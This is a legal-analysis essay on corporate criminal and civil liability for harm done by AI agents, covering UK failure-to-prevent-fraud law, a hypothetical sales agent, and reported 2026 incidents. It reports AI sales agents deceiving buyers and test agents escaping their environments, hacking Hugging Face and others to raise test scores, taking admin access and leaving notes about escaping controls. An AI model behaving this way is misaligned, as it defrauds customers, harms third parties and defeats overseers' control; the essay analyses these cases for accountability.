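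The associated person must have committed one of the listed frauds, which include fraud by false representation and false accounting, or have helped someone else commit one. Prosecutors don't have to charge that person, but without a conviction they must prove the underlying fraud, including the state of mind it requires, beyond reasonable doubt in the company's trial.

The intended benefit is usually easier to prove. The company doesn't have to gain anything, and helping it doesn't have to be the main motive. In the guidance's example, a salesperson misleads customers to earn more commission. Because the commission depends on the company making a sale, a court can infer that the salesperson also intended to benefit the company.

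The company then has to show that, more likely than not, its procedures were reasonable or it was reasonable to have none. The guidance sets out six principles: commitment from senior management, risk assessment, proportionate procedures, due diligence, communication and training, and monitoring and review. Whether a company followed them doesn't by itself decide whether it has a defence. But according to the guidance, a court will rarely think it reasonable for a company not to have assessed its risks at all.

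The guidance mentions AI only briefly, in a question about whether new technologies create opportunities for fraud. Its question about whether bonuses and commissions encourage fraud may be more useful here. That question concerns staff, but a company should ask the same thing about an AI agent whose only instruction is to maximise revenue.

*How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, recommends that companies record where they use AI, have a person check statements before they go out, and retain prompts and drafts so that they can later reconstruct who approved what. Retained prompts can also help the prosecution if they show an employee asking for something misleading.

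The penalty is a fine, with no upper limit in England and Wales. Individual managers can't be guilty of this offence, though they can be guilty of the underlying fraud.

### Can software be the "associated person"?

Suppose a large company's automated sales agent deceives buyers and no human knows. Section 199 then applies only if the agent itself can be the "person" who commits the fraud.

On a narrow reading, an AI system can't be an associated person. "Person" in a British statute covers human beings and bodies such as companies, and Legal Cheek quotes the Law Commission as saying that AI systems "do not currently have separate legal personality". The associated person must also commit a fraud offence, and fraud by false representation requires dishonesty and knowledge. On this reading, if the deception came from the software alone, there was no fraud for the company to prevent.

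A prosecutor could argue for a wider reading. The Act requires courts to consider "all the relevant circumstances" when deciding whether someone performs services for a company. According to the guidance, an agent is typically anyone with authority to make contracts on the company's behalf, and the phone shop's software makes contracts with buyers. Parliament wanted companies to stop frauds that benefit them, and it would be odd if a company could avoid the offence by replacing dishonest sales staff with software that gives buyers the same false information. To prove dishonesty, the prosecutor could use Diamantis's argument about patterns.

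The narrow reading is much more convincing. The words about circumstances help a court decide what work a person is doing, but they don't make a program a person. The wider reading also needs a second fiction, that the program was dishonest. English courts are reluctant to extend a criminal offence in this way. Parliament can legislate for machines when it wants to, as it did in the Fraud Act, which covers false statements submitted to machines.

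Section 199 can still apply if a person dishonestly uses the software's output. WilmerHale describes a finance director who approves an AI-drafted announcement that a project has become a profitable contract, knowing that nobody has signed it yet. The director wants to raise the share price and assumes that the AI system will get the blame if anyone complains. WilmerHale considers it "largely irrelevant" that the error began with the AI, since the director chose to release a statement that might be untrue.

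That example works because a human read the statement first. When a sales agent holds 10,000 conversations, nobody reads its messages before the buyers do, so the prosecutor would have to rely on a decision about the agent as a whole, such as the decision to launch it or leave it running.

### The phone shop as a large company

Suppose now that the phone shop is a British chain with 400 employees and a turnover of £60 million, and that it also sells to Americans. An employee runs the sales agent, and the five versions of the owner become five versions of this employee. The chain's liability would depend on which one it had hired:

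| Employee in charge of the agent | US wire fraud by the company | English fraud by the company | Failure to prevent fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, who ordered the lies | Yes | Only if A is a senior manager | Yes, unless procedures were reasonable |
| B, who read the lies and left the agent running | Probably | Probably, if B is a senior manager | Probably, unless procedures were reasonable |
| C, who launched it after seeing lies in tests | Doubtful | Arguable, if C is a senior manager | Arguable, unless procedures were reasonable |
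| D, who never looked | No | No | No |
| E, who checked carefully | No | No | No |

A's case shows how much the choice of offence matters. Suppose the chain banned false claims, required a second person to approve any change to the agent's instructions, and read a sample of transcripts every week. Suppose also that A got round the approval system late one night, and that the chain discovered the lies four days later and refunded the buyers. The chain would have a good defence to a charge of failing to prevent fraud. In the United States, those precautions might persuade a prosecutor not to charge the chain, but they would give it no defence.

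If A was head of online sales, and online sales brought in a third of the chain's revenue, A was probably a senior manager. The chain could then be guilty of fraud in England as well, and its precautions wouldn't help. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains that a company can be charged with fraud, failure to prevent fraud or both when a senior manager commits the fraud, but only with failure to prevent fraud when someone more junior does.

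In a large company, B's knowledge and control may belong to different people. A customer-service clerk who reads the transcripts on day 10 but can't change the agent probably doesn't commit fraud by saying nothing. If the clerk tells the head of online sales, who leaves the agent running to meet a quarterly target, the head may well have committed fraud and made the company guilty too. Managers could therefore be tempted to discourage staff from reporting bad news, although a manager who did so deliberately would risk a finding of wilful blindness.

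The case against C depends on the argument that launching a sales agent implies that its answers are a fair guide to what the shop sells. If a court accepted this and found C dishonest, C's fraud would be enough for section 199 even if C was a junior product manager. The chain would then find it hard to argue that its procedures were reasonable, because they let one junior employee launch an agent that had given false answers in 4 of 100 test sales.

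The result for D is the strangest. D's chain is not guilty of failing to prevent fraud, because D was only careless and nobody else knew about the lies. Yet the chain may have had no risk assessment, testing or monitoring, which is what the guidance warns against. A chain with much better procedures could be convicted because one employee dishonestly evaded them. Prosecutors could still charge D's chain with misleading consumers under the 2024 Act, and its lack of testing would probably defeat a due-diligence defence to that charge.

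## Deciding whether to charge: the AI agents that broke into other organisations in 2026

Before charging anyone, a prosecutor has to consider whether a conviction is likely and whether a prosecution would be worthwhile. A series of break-ins by AI agents in 2026 raised both questions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that AI systems they were testing had entered other organisations' computers without permission. A person who did this could expect a hacking charge, but nobody at the four companies seems to have told the systems to do it.

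### The tests that prosecutors apply

Under the US Justice Department's *Principles of Federal Prosecution*, federal prosecutors should bring a charge only if they believe that the conduct is a federal offence and that the admissible evidence will probably convince an unbiased jury of guilt beyond reasonable doubt and be enough to uphold the conviction on appeal.

Even then, a prosecutor should decline the case if it would serve no substantial federal interest, if another jurisdiction can prosecute effectively, or if there is an adequate non-criminal alternative. The federal interest depends on factors such as the seriousness of the offence, the deterrent effect of a prosecution, the defendant's culpability and the government's enforcement priorities. The prosecutor should not consider the time and money investigators have already spent. The principles are internal guidance, so a defendant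 can't ask a court to enforce them.

In England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service's *The Code for Crown Prosecutors* sets out a two-stage test. The evidential stage requires a realistic prospect of conviction, which means that a conviction is more likely than not. At the public interest stage, prosecutors consider the harm, the suspect's culpability, whether the offending is likely to continue, and whether a prosecution would be proportionate. A case that fails the evidential stage must stop, "no matter how serious or sensitive it may be".

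Owner A's case would easily pass on the evidence in both countries. But if the buyers lost only about $16,000 between them, a federal prosecutor might leave the case to state prosecutors. An English prosecutor would probably think that the planning, the profit and the 400 victims justified a charge. A fraud charge against Owner D would fail on the evidence in either country.

### The break-ins

The best-documented incident happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental AI models when agents running on them reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for material that would raise their test scores, according to YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties,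 and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own.

Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies* that Anthropic then reviewed its own models and found that they had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Tucker (2026) reported in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that Meta had blamed a "misconfiguration" for a model that reached the internet and hacked another company, and that Google had made a similar disclosure. The companies have described the break-ins as unintended results of testing.

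### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The obvious federal charge is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which covers companies as well as individuals. Its offences are in the U.S. Code's *Title 18 § 1030*, and every one of them requires some form of knowledge or intent:

| Clause | What it covers | Required fault | Maximum prison sentence for a first offence |
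|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) | Obtaining national security secrets and passing them on or keeping them | Knowing access, then wilful disclosure or retention | 10 years |
| (a)(2) | Obtaining information from a computer | Intentional access | 1 year, or 5 in more serious cases, such as hacking for commercial advantage |
| (a)(3) | Entering a non-public federal government computer | Intentional access | 1 year |
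| (a)(4) | Entering a computer to further a fraud | Knowing access and intent to defraud | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending code or commands that damage a computer | Knowing transmission and intentional damage | 1 or 10 years, depending on the harm, and more for serious injury or death |
| (a)(5)(B) | Entering a computer and recklessly damaging it | Intentional access and recklessness about the damage | 1 or 5 years, depending on the harm |
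| (a)(5)(C) | Entering a computer and causing damage and loss | Intentional access, but no fault about the damage | 1 year |
| (a)(6) | Trafficking in passwords | Knowledge and intent to defraud | 1 year |
| (a)(7) | Making threats about a computer or its data | Intent to extort | 5 years |

Most of these clauses clearly don't fit the attack on Hugging Face. The company isn't a federal agency, nobody has suggested that the agents took national security secrets, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant to defraud Hugging Face or extort money from it.

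Clause (a)(2) describes the agents' conduct best, because they entered Hugging Face's systems to get information. But the defendant must have accessed the computer intentionally, and OpenAI's staff apparently didn't know the agents were there.

Clauses (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C) both require intentional access without authorisation, although (B) requires only recklessness about the damage and (C) requires no fault about it at all. They are meant for someone like a student who intentionally breaks into a university's computer to look around and crashes it by accident. The Ninth Circuit's *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, makes intentional access without authorisation the first thing that the government must prove. The government can't prove this by showing only that a company was reckless about whether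 its agents would break in.

Clause (a)(5)(A) doesn't mention access. A prosecutor could argue that engineers who start a hacking test knowingly cause agents to send commands. But the engineers must also have intended to damage a computer without authorisation, and nothing made public suggests they did. "Damage" covers only impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system, so copying a file and leaving the original intact might not count.

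Hugging Face would have much the same difficulty if it sued under the Act, because victims can claim compensation only for a violation, which requires intent. The Act also bars claims for the negligent design of software, but Hugging Face could still bring an ordinary negligence claim under state law.

The Justice Department has narrowed the Act further through its charging policy. Under that policy, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, prosecutors should not charge unauthorised access unless the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. They should also decline to prosecute good-faith security research, which means accessing a computer solely to test or fix a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. OpenAI could point out that it was doing research, but its agents were not in Hugging Face's systems to help make them safer. OpenAI's better argument is that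 it never intended to access those systems.

English law would probably lead to the same result. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 has an offence of recklessly impairing a computer, but the defendant must know that the act is unauthorised. If one of the victims had been British, a prosecutor would have struggled to get past the evidential stage unless someone at the company had known about the break-in while it was happening.

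### If employees had done it

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made the best-known argument that the conduct was criminal. He told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI's incidents would make them read like an indictment that included a confession. Johnson (2026) quoted this remark in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* and then asked other lawyers whether a charge would work.

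Ohm is right that if an employee had hacked Hugging Face to do well on a work assignment, OpenAI might well be guilty too under the American rule of corporate liability.

But replacing the agents with employees also adds the missing fault element. An employee who breaks into a computer knows what they are doing, and the law attributes that knowledge to the employer, but it has no settled rule for attributing anything similar from software. The substitution therefore doesn't show that the company meant to break into anything.

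Ohm's comparison is more persuasive as a criticism of the law. It seems wrong for a company's liability to depend on whether it gave a task to a person or to software that works in much the same way. Diamantis's proposal to treat some software as an employee of the company would remove that difference, but no court has adopted it for hacking.

Two former Justice Department officials thought that a charge would be very difficult. Leonard Bailey, who led the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. He also doubted that amending it would necessarily help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Kiran Raj, a specialist in cybersecurity law, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of the companies was trying to break into other organisations. He thought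 it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company, even if the agent acted intentionally in some sense.

Bailey and Raj seem to be right about the evidence made public so far. The companies told their agents to do well on tests, which an agent can do without breaking into anything. Similarly, the phone shop owner's instruction to maximise revenue gave the shop's agent a reason to lie but did not require it to.

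### What the companies knew

The argument for a charge is stronger if the break-ins continue. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law who works on cybersecurity and AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company could plausibly claim not to have known that its agents might do this. He thought that after several incidents, another would be "at a minimum knowing".

What OpenAI said when it disclosed the July attack gives this some support. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented but also said it expected such attacks to become more common (Rowe, 2026, *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*). A company that reran a similar test in October with no better precautions could hardly claim that the result surprised it.

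Even so, Kajunju's argument probably proves recklessness and not intentional access. A company that runs thousands of tests may know that an agent will eventually break out of one, but not know that an agent is inside a particular organisation's computer today. Owner C's case raised the same problem of statistical knowledge. The Justice Department's policy makes this harder still for prosecutors, because it requires the defendant to have known the facts about the access at the time.

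Michael Zweiback, who used to lead the cyber and intellectual property section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, was more open to prosecution. He told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an escaped agent caused substantial damage, he said, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened a congressional inquiry in September, also called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

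They may be right about the recklessness, but under this Act recklessness isn't enough to make the break-in itself a crime. If an escaped agent shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died as a result, a state prosecutor could consider a charge of reckless homicide or manslaughter, neither of which requires intentional access. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to someone who owns a tiger and doesn't lock its cage. The comparison works well for a death or a claim for damages, but much less well for a crime defined as intentionally entering a computer.

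The most important factual dispute is what OpenAI knew before the attack. The California Attorney General alleges that in the preceding weeks the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. Criminal law treats ignoring and missing such signs very differently. A manager who understood the signs and ignored them would resemble Owner B, who read the transcripts and left the agent running, while one who missed them would resemble Owner D, and negligence isn't enough for any offence in the Act.

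OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. If so, nobody at OpenAI could have decided to let the attack continue before then. California treats the delay as evidence of poor monitoring, which it may well be, but it also makes a hacking charge harder to prove.

### What the federal government has said

On 2 June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The order names the federal laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud, and specifically covers people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully and then use that data for a criminal or unlawful purpose. The Congressional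 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the Attorney General's task as a continuing one with no deadline.

The order would help a prosecutor show a substantial federal interest, because enforcement priorities are one of the factors in the *Principles of Federal Prosecution*. It can't change what a prosecutor has to prove, since only Congress can rewrite the offences. Its wording also fits a criminal who sends an agent to steal data much better than a company whose agent escapes from a test, because the company didn't use AI in order to break in.

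The FBI's director, Kash Patel, seemed to have the same distinction in mind. At a congressional hearing in September he called the attacks "the new frontier", but said the bureau should use its resources against people who create such models in order to commit crimes. Read literally, that would exclude all four companies. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less specific, saying the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate anyone associated with it who broke the criminal law.

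Tucker reported on 24 September that the FBI had not announced any investigation. As of early December 2026, no criminal charges over the break-ins appear to be public. An investigation could still be under way, since federal prosecutors often spend months presenting evidence to a grand jury in secret.

If prosecutors did find enough evidence, they would still have to weigh the federal interest. Hacking by AI agents is a new kind of wrongdoing, and a conviction might make every AI company more careful about testing. Under the Justice Department's policy on the Act, deterrence may matter more in new or expanding areas of crime. But the companies were not trying to steal anything, and they published accounts of what had happened. Prosecutors might hesitate to punish a company for a disclosure that they want its competitors to copy. They would also have to consider whether a civil case could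 deal with the problem well enough, and California has since brought one.

### California's civil suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. He says the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

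In the suit, the California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI's agents entered or attacked databases of widely used code, informational websites and foreign government databases containing health information. Some agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. The company told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to YAC News, the complaint compares this with 27 incidents that OpenAI had reported publicly.

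Some of the 80 escapes may not have been break-ins, because an agent could escape its restrictions without entering anyone else's computer. A criminal case would also depend largely on when OpenAI's staff found out about the escapes. If they had recorded dozens before July and carried on testing, that would be strong evidence of recklessness, whereas discovering most of them afterwards in old logs would suggest that their monitoring was poor.

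Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public. The company had said that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but according to the complaint, it broke its own policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages.

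The state didn't explain in its complaint why it chose a civil suit, but a civil suit has obvious advantages. The state normally has to meet only the lower civil standard of proof. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a business practice can be "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody intended to. The state's own hacking offences generally require the defendant to have acted knowingly, so a state criminal charge would have faced much the same difficulty as a federal one.

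A public nuisance is an interference with something that the public shares, such as a road or a river, and a defendant can be liable even if it didn't intend the interference. The claim could still fail, because OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed particular organisations and not the public as a whole, and some courts have refused to extend nuisance law to new problems. In 2021, for example, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson. California's courts have been more receptive. In 2017 a California appeals court held that former makers of lead paint had to help pay for removing it from older homes, but only because they had promoted the paint knowing that it was dangerous. Bonta may therefore have to prove what OpenAI knew about the risk, though not that anyone intended a break-in.

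The state is asking for an injunction, restitution, the surrender of gains, an order to end the nuisance, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalties would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, they would come to $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted a million customers who had seen misleading statements, they could reach $5 billion. An order that changed how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than either amount.

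OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, complained that the state had singled out one company when all the leading AI labs had found the same problem, according to YAC News. OpenAI also said it took the problem seriously and had been open with Bonta's office. It has a point about fairness, since three competitors disclosed similar break-ins and this suit doesn't name them. But similar incidents at other labs don't excuse OpenAI's own conduct, and because those labs had noticed the same danger, it may be harder to call the attack unforeseeable.

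*15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported that in August fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, including any notes the agent had left for future versions of itself about escaping the company's controls. Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reported that the state's claims included negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, none of which requires proof of a guilty mind.

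Johnson reported that some lawyers favoured another civil route through the Federal Trade Commission, which could treat break-ins by AI agents as an unfair or deceptive trade practice.

Civil enforcement is probably a better place to start than prosecution in a case like this, because a court can order safer testing without proof that anyone intended the harm. However, a wealthy company may treat penalties as a cost of doing business, and no manager goes to prison.

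### Evidence that would change the analysis

A civil suit may also produce evidence for a criminal case. Bonta's lawyers can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Employees may refuse to answer if their answers might incriminate them, but a company has no such right under the US Constitution.

Suppose that during the attack an engineer had written, "They're inside Hugging Face, but the scores are great, so let it finish." No such message has become public, but it would show that the engineer knew the access was unauthorised and chose to let it continue. A prosecutor could then argue that from that moment the engineer was intentionally using the agents to access Hugging Face's computers. If the engineer did this as part of the job and for OpenAI's benefit, the company could be guilty too.

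How the company set up the test could also matter. If managers knew that agents could reach the highest scores only by taking material from outside, and kept rewarding those scores, they would be closer to an owner who sets a sales target that honest sales can't meet. An order to stop recording the agents' internet traffic, given just after someone noticed something suspicious, could support a finding of wilful blindness.

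A charge based on knowledge would be very weak if records showed that engineers had investigated each warning and sincerely believed they had fixed the problem, even if the repairs were poor. Evidence that they had stopped a test as soon as they learned an agent had got out of it would also help the company.

Prosecutors might do better to look at what people said about the testing. If an executive told customers that the company monitored its experiments closely, knew that this was false, and said it to win their business, a prosecutor could consider wire fraud. The agents' state of mind wouldn't matter, because a person would have told the lie. Bonta alleges that the company's statements were misleading, but a fraud conviction would require proof that someone knew they were false and made them to get money.

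## Proposals to punish carelessness when an AI agent does harm

No charge clearly fitted the break-ins of 2026, because nobody at the AI companies seems to have intended them. Several politicians and scholars want to change the law so that recklessness or carelessness would be enough. Most of their proposals deal with hacking, violence or harm to children, and few would cover an agent that cheats customers.

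### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill on 1 October 2026, the day after a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that the operators and developers of an AI agent could face criminal charges and civil claims if the agent hacked someone.

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that the two groups would face different tests. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. This wording is puzzling because recklessness is a state of mind, which software doesn't have. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Hawley has described the bill more simply, as making users liable for reckless deployment and AI firms liable for reckless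 design. If that is right, an operator who noticed a serious risk of hacking and ran the agent anyway would be guilty. If the operator must know what the agent is going to do, the bill would change the law much less.

Developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. "Should have known" usually means negligence rather than Hawley's "reckless design". Unless the bill also requires a gross failure, ordinary carelessness might be enough, as it was for the railway supervisor in the Alaskan oil spill. The leading AI companies already test their models for hacking skills, so they could rarely deny knowing about them, and a trial would mostly be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. It makes sense to expect more of developers than of operators, since an operator such as a retailer can't examine how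 an agent was trained.

The summaries mention no separate defence. A developer would argue that its safeguards were reasonable, and the prosecution would have to prove that they weren't. Hawley says the existing criminal penalties for hacking would apply, and Murphy has said executives could go to prison. State attorneys general could also bring cases, which would be unusual because states normally prosecute only under their own criminal laws.

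Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote that they had announced plans to do so. Even if Congress passes the bill, prosecutors couldn't use it against OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

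### Florida's investigation and proposed offence

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). The investigation concerns Phoenix Ikner, who is accused of killing two people at Florida State University a year earlier. Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT advised Ikner on weapons, timing and location.

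Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). The state is relying on accomplice liability in its criminal investigation of OpenAI.

That fits this case better than it fits the phone shop, because here a human may have committed the main crime. But prosecutors would still need to find a person at OpenAI who wanted the crime to happen, however bad the chatbot's answers were.

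The state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, along with the names of its senior managers and ChatGPT staff as of three dates. These records might show that the company handled threats carelessly, but it is hard to see how company policies could show that anyone wanted a shooting. The state later expanded the investigation to include the killing of two University of South Florida students, and the investigation was still open in September.

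On 8 September, Uthmeier proposed a new offence, perhaps because he doubts the existing law is enough. The offence would apply to companies that own, control or distribute an AI system that takes part in a crime, including those with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* lists the penalties as fines, payments to victims, court-ordered monitoring and suspension of the company's activity in the state.

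The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reported that Uthmeier's office had not specified what the company must have known or intended. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* reported that it was unclear when a system would count as having "participated" in a crime. His office has not described any defence either.

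The proposal's effect would depend on those details. If a company were guilty whenever a customer used its chatbot to plan a crime, no popular chatbot could operate lawfully in Florida. If the company had to intend the crime, the offence would add little to the law on accomplices. Uthmeier seems to care about executives' states of mind. In WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026), he asked "What intentionality was there?" and how aware the executives had been of the crimes. Florida's legislature won't consider the proposal before March 2027 unless the governor calls a special session.

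### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley and four other senators introduced a bill on chatbots and children in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, according to his office in *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025). Companies would also have to check users' ages, as Roll Call reported in *Senators unveil bipartisan chatbot child safety bill* (2025).

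As introduced, the bill would also make it a crime to design, develop or provide a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it poses a risk of drawing minors into sexual conduct. A similar offence would cover chatbots that encourage suicide, self-harm or violence. Each offence would carry a fine of up to $100,000. A company that was unaware of the danger would not be guilty, however careless it had been.

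The first of these offences avoids the problem of statistical knowledge that makes Owner C hard to charge with fraud. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone foresaw harm to a particular child, because the crime is to supply a chatbot despite knowing that it is dangerous. A similar law on sales agents would cover C, whose test results showed what the agent might do. But the law would need to set a minimum level of risk, because every sales agent poses some risk of misleading a customer, and a company shouldn't be guilty of a crime just because it knows that.

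### Slabe's offence of failing to prevent harm

Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, published his proposal in August 2026. It adapts the British offence of failing to prevent fraud, and no legislature has taken it up.

The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by the statute, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. "Deployed" would include internal use, so a company could not avoid liability by saying it was only running a test. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe doesn't propose a particular fine and focuses more on what a court could order after a conviction, such as withdrawing a model or disabling one of its capabilities.

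The British offence applies only if a person first commits fraud, so it probably doesn't cover lies told by software alone. Slabe avoids this gap by requiring harm instead of an underlying crime.

That creates a new difficulty, because lawful conduct causes harm too. A pricing agent that finds cheaper suppliers might drive a rival out of business and cost the rival's owner millions. A statute would have to list the kinds of harm that count, and once it included deception, legislators would have to define deception by a machine.

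The words "developed and deployed" also limit the offence to those who did both. A shop that rents its sales agent from a software firm has deployed it but not developed it, so the offence would not apply to the shop. It might not apply to the firm either, if "deployed" means putting the agent to work. Slabe is mainly concerned with the large AI laboratories, which both develop and deploy agents.

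### Ayres and Balkin's objective standards

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who teach law at Yale, begin a broader argument in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) by noting that many rules make liability depend on intention, which AI programs don't have in the way people do. People who use AI might therefore escape responsibility for things that would have been unlawful if an employee had done them.

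They propose judging an AI agent's behaviour by objective standards and holding the people and organisations that use it to those standards. A court could require reasonable care, impose strict liability, or presume that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. They argue that replacing a human agent with a program should not lower anyone's duty of care.

This is a general approach rather than a draft offence, so it has no set penalty or defence. It works well for its main examples, defamation and copyright, where claimants usually sue for damages. It would be much harder to use in a fraud trial. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a homicide conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The jury might have thought this meant the prosecution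 didn't have to prove intent. England had a similar presumption for murder for a few years, until Parliament rejected it in section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967. A jury can still infer intent from what was foreseeable, but it doesn't have to.

Legislators could instead create a new offence that requires only carelessness. The principle of equal treatment doesn't quite justify this, however. If a sole trader's human assistant lied to customers and the trader carelessly failed to notice, the trader would not be guilty of fraud. If the law treated software like the assistant, Owner D would not be guilty either. The principle makes the most difference for American companies, which are guilty of their employees' frauds.

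### What the proposals would change for Owners C, D and E

The AI Agent Accountability Act would not affect any of the three, because their agent lied to customers but did not hack anyone. The GUARD Act would not affect them either.

One federal bill, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, would make it an offence to use AI to impersonate a real or fictitious person to obtain money, according to WGMD's *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act*. The offence keeps the usual fault element, "intent to defraud", according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026), so it would not cover an owner who never meant to deceive anyone. The bill is aimed at criminals who clone a chief executive's voice to obtain money, which is already wire fraud.

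Florida's proposal might apply to fraud, since Uthmeier also wants to hold AI companies responsible when scammers use their products. The clearest target would be the developer of the agent that Owner A told to lie. With C, D and E, a court would first have to decide whether the agent took part in a crime. There may be no crime if C's state of mind falls short of fraud and D and E are plainly innocent of it.

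The remaining ideas would cover the phone shop only if legislators adapted them:

| Adapted rule | Owner C | Owner D | Owner E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A GUARD-style offence of supplying a sales agent despite a known, serious risk of deception | Guilty | Not guilty, unless D suspected the risk | Not guilty |
| Slabe's offence, extended to deployers and to customers' losses | Probably guilty | Probably guilty | Depends on whether E can prove reasonable precautions |
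| An offence of failing to take reasonable care, based on Ayres and Balkin | Guilty | Probably guilty | Probably not guilty |

Slabe's threshold could still exclude all three. The buyers may have lost about $16,000 in total, far less harm than the disasters he has in mind would cause.

Of these, the GUARD-style offence seems the most useful addition to American law. C launched the agent knowing that it invented warranties, which is much worse than carelessness, yet wire fraud may not cover it. D could already be charged with misdemeanours in California and Texas. In Britain, the rules on misleading consumers already cover much of what an extended version of Slabe's offence would.

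### Punishing people who meant no harm

A criminal conviction condemns the defendant as well as imposing a penalty. Opponents of these proposals can argue that nobody deserves to be convicted for failing to predict what a complicated machine would do.

Slabe agrees with part of this objection. He would use strict liability for breaches such as missing a reporting deadline, but not for a serious crime. He thinks convicting a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation the offence is meant to express. He describes the offence he proposes as one of negligence, which is a kind of fault. As an adviser in Australia, he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences under which an officer whose negligence causes a death can be imprisoned for up to 25 years.

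Those offences cover deaths, though, as do most of the older crimes of negligence. It doesn't follow that a careless person should go to prison because software produced false statements or copied files.

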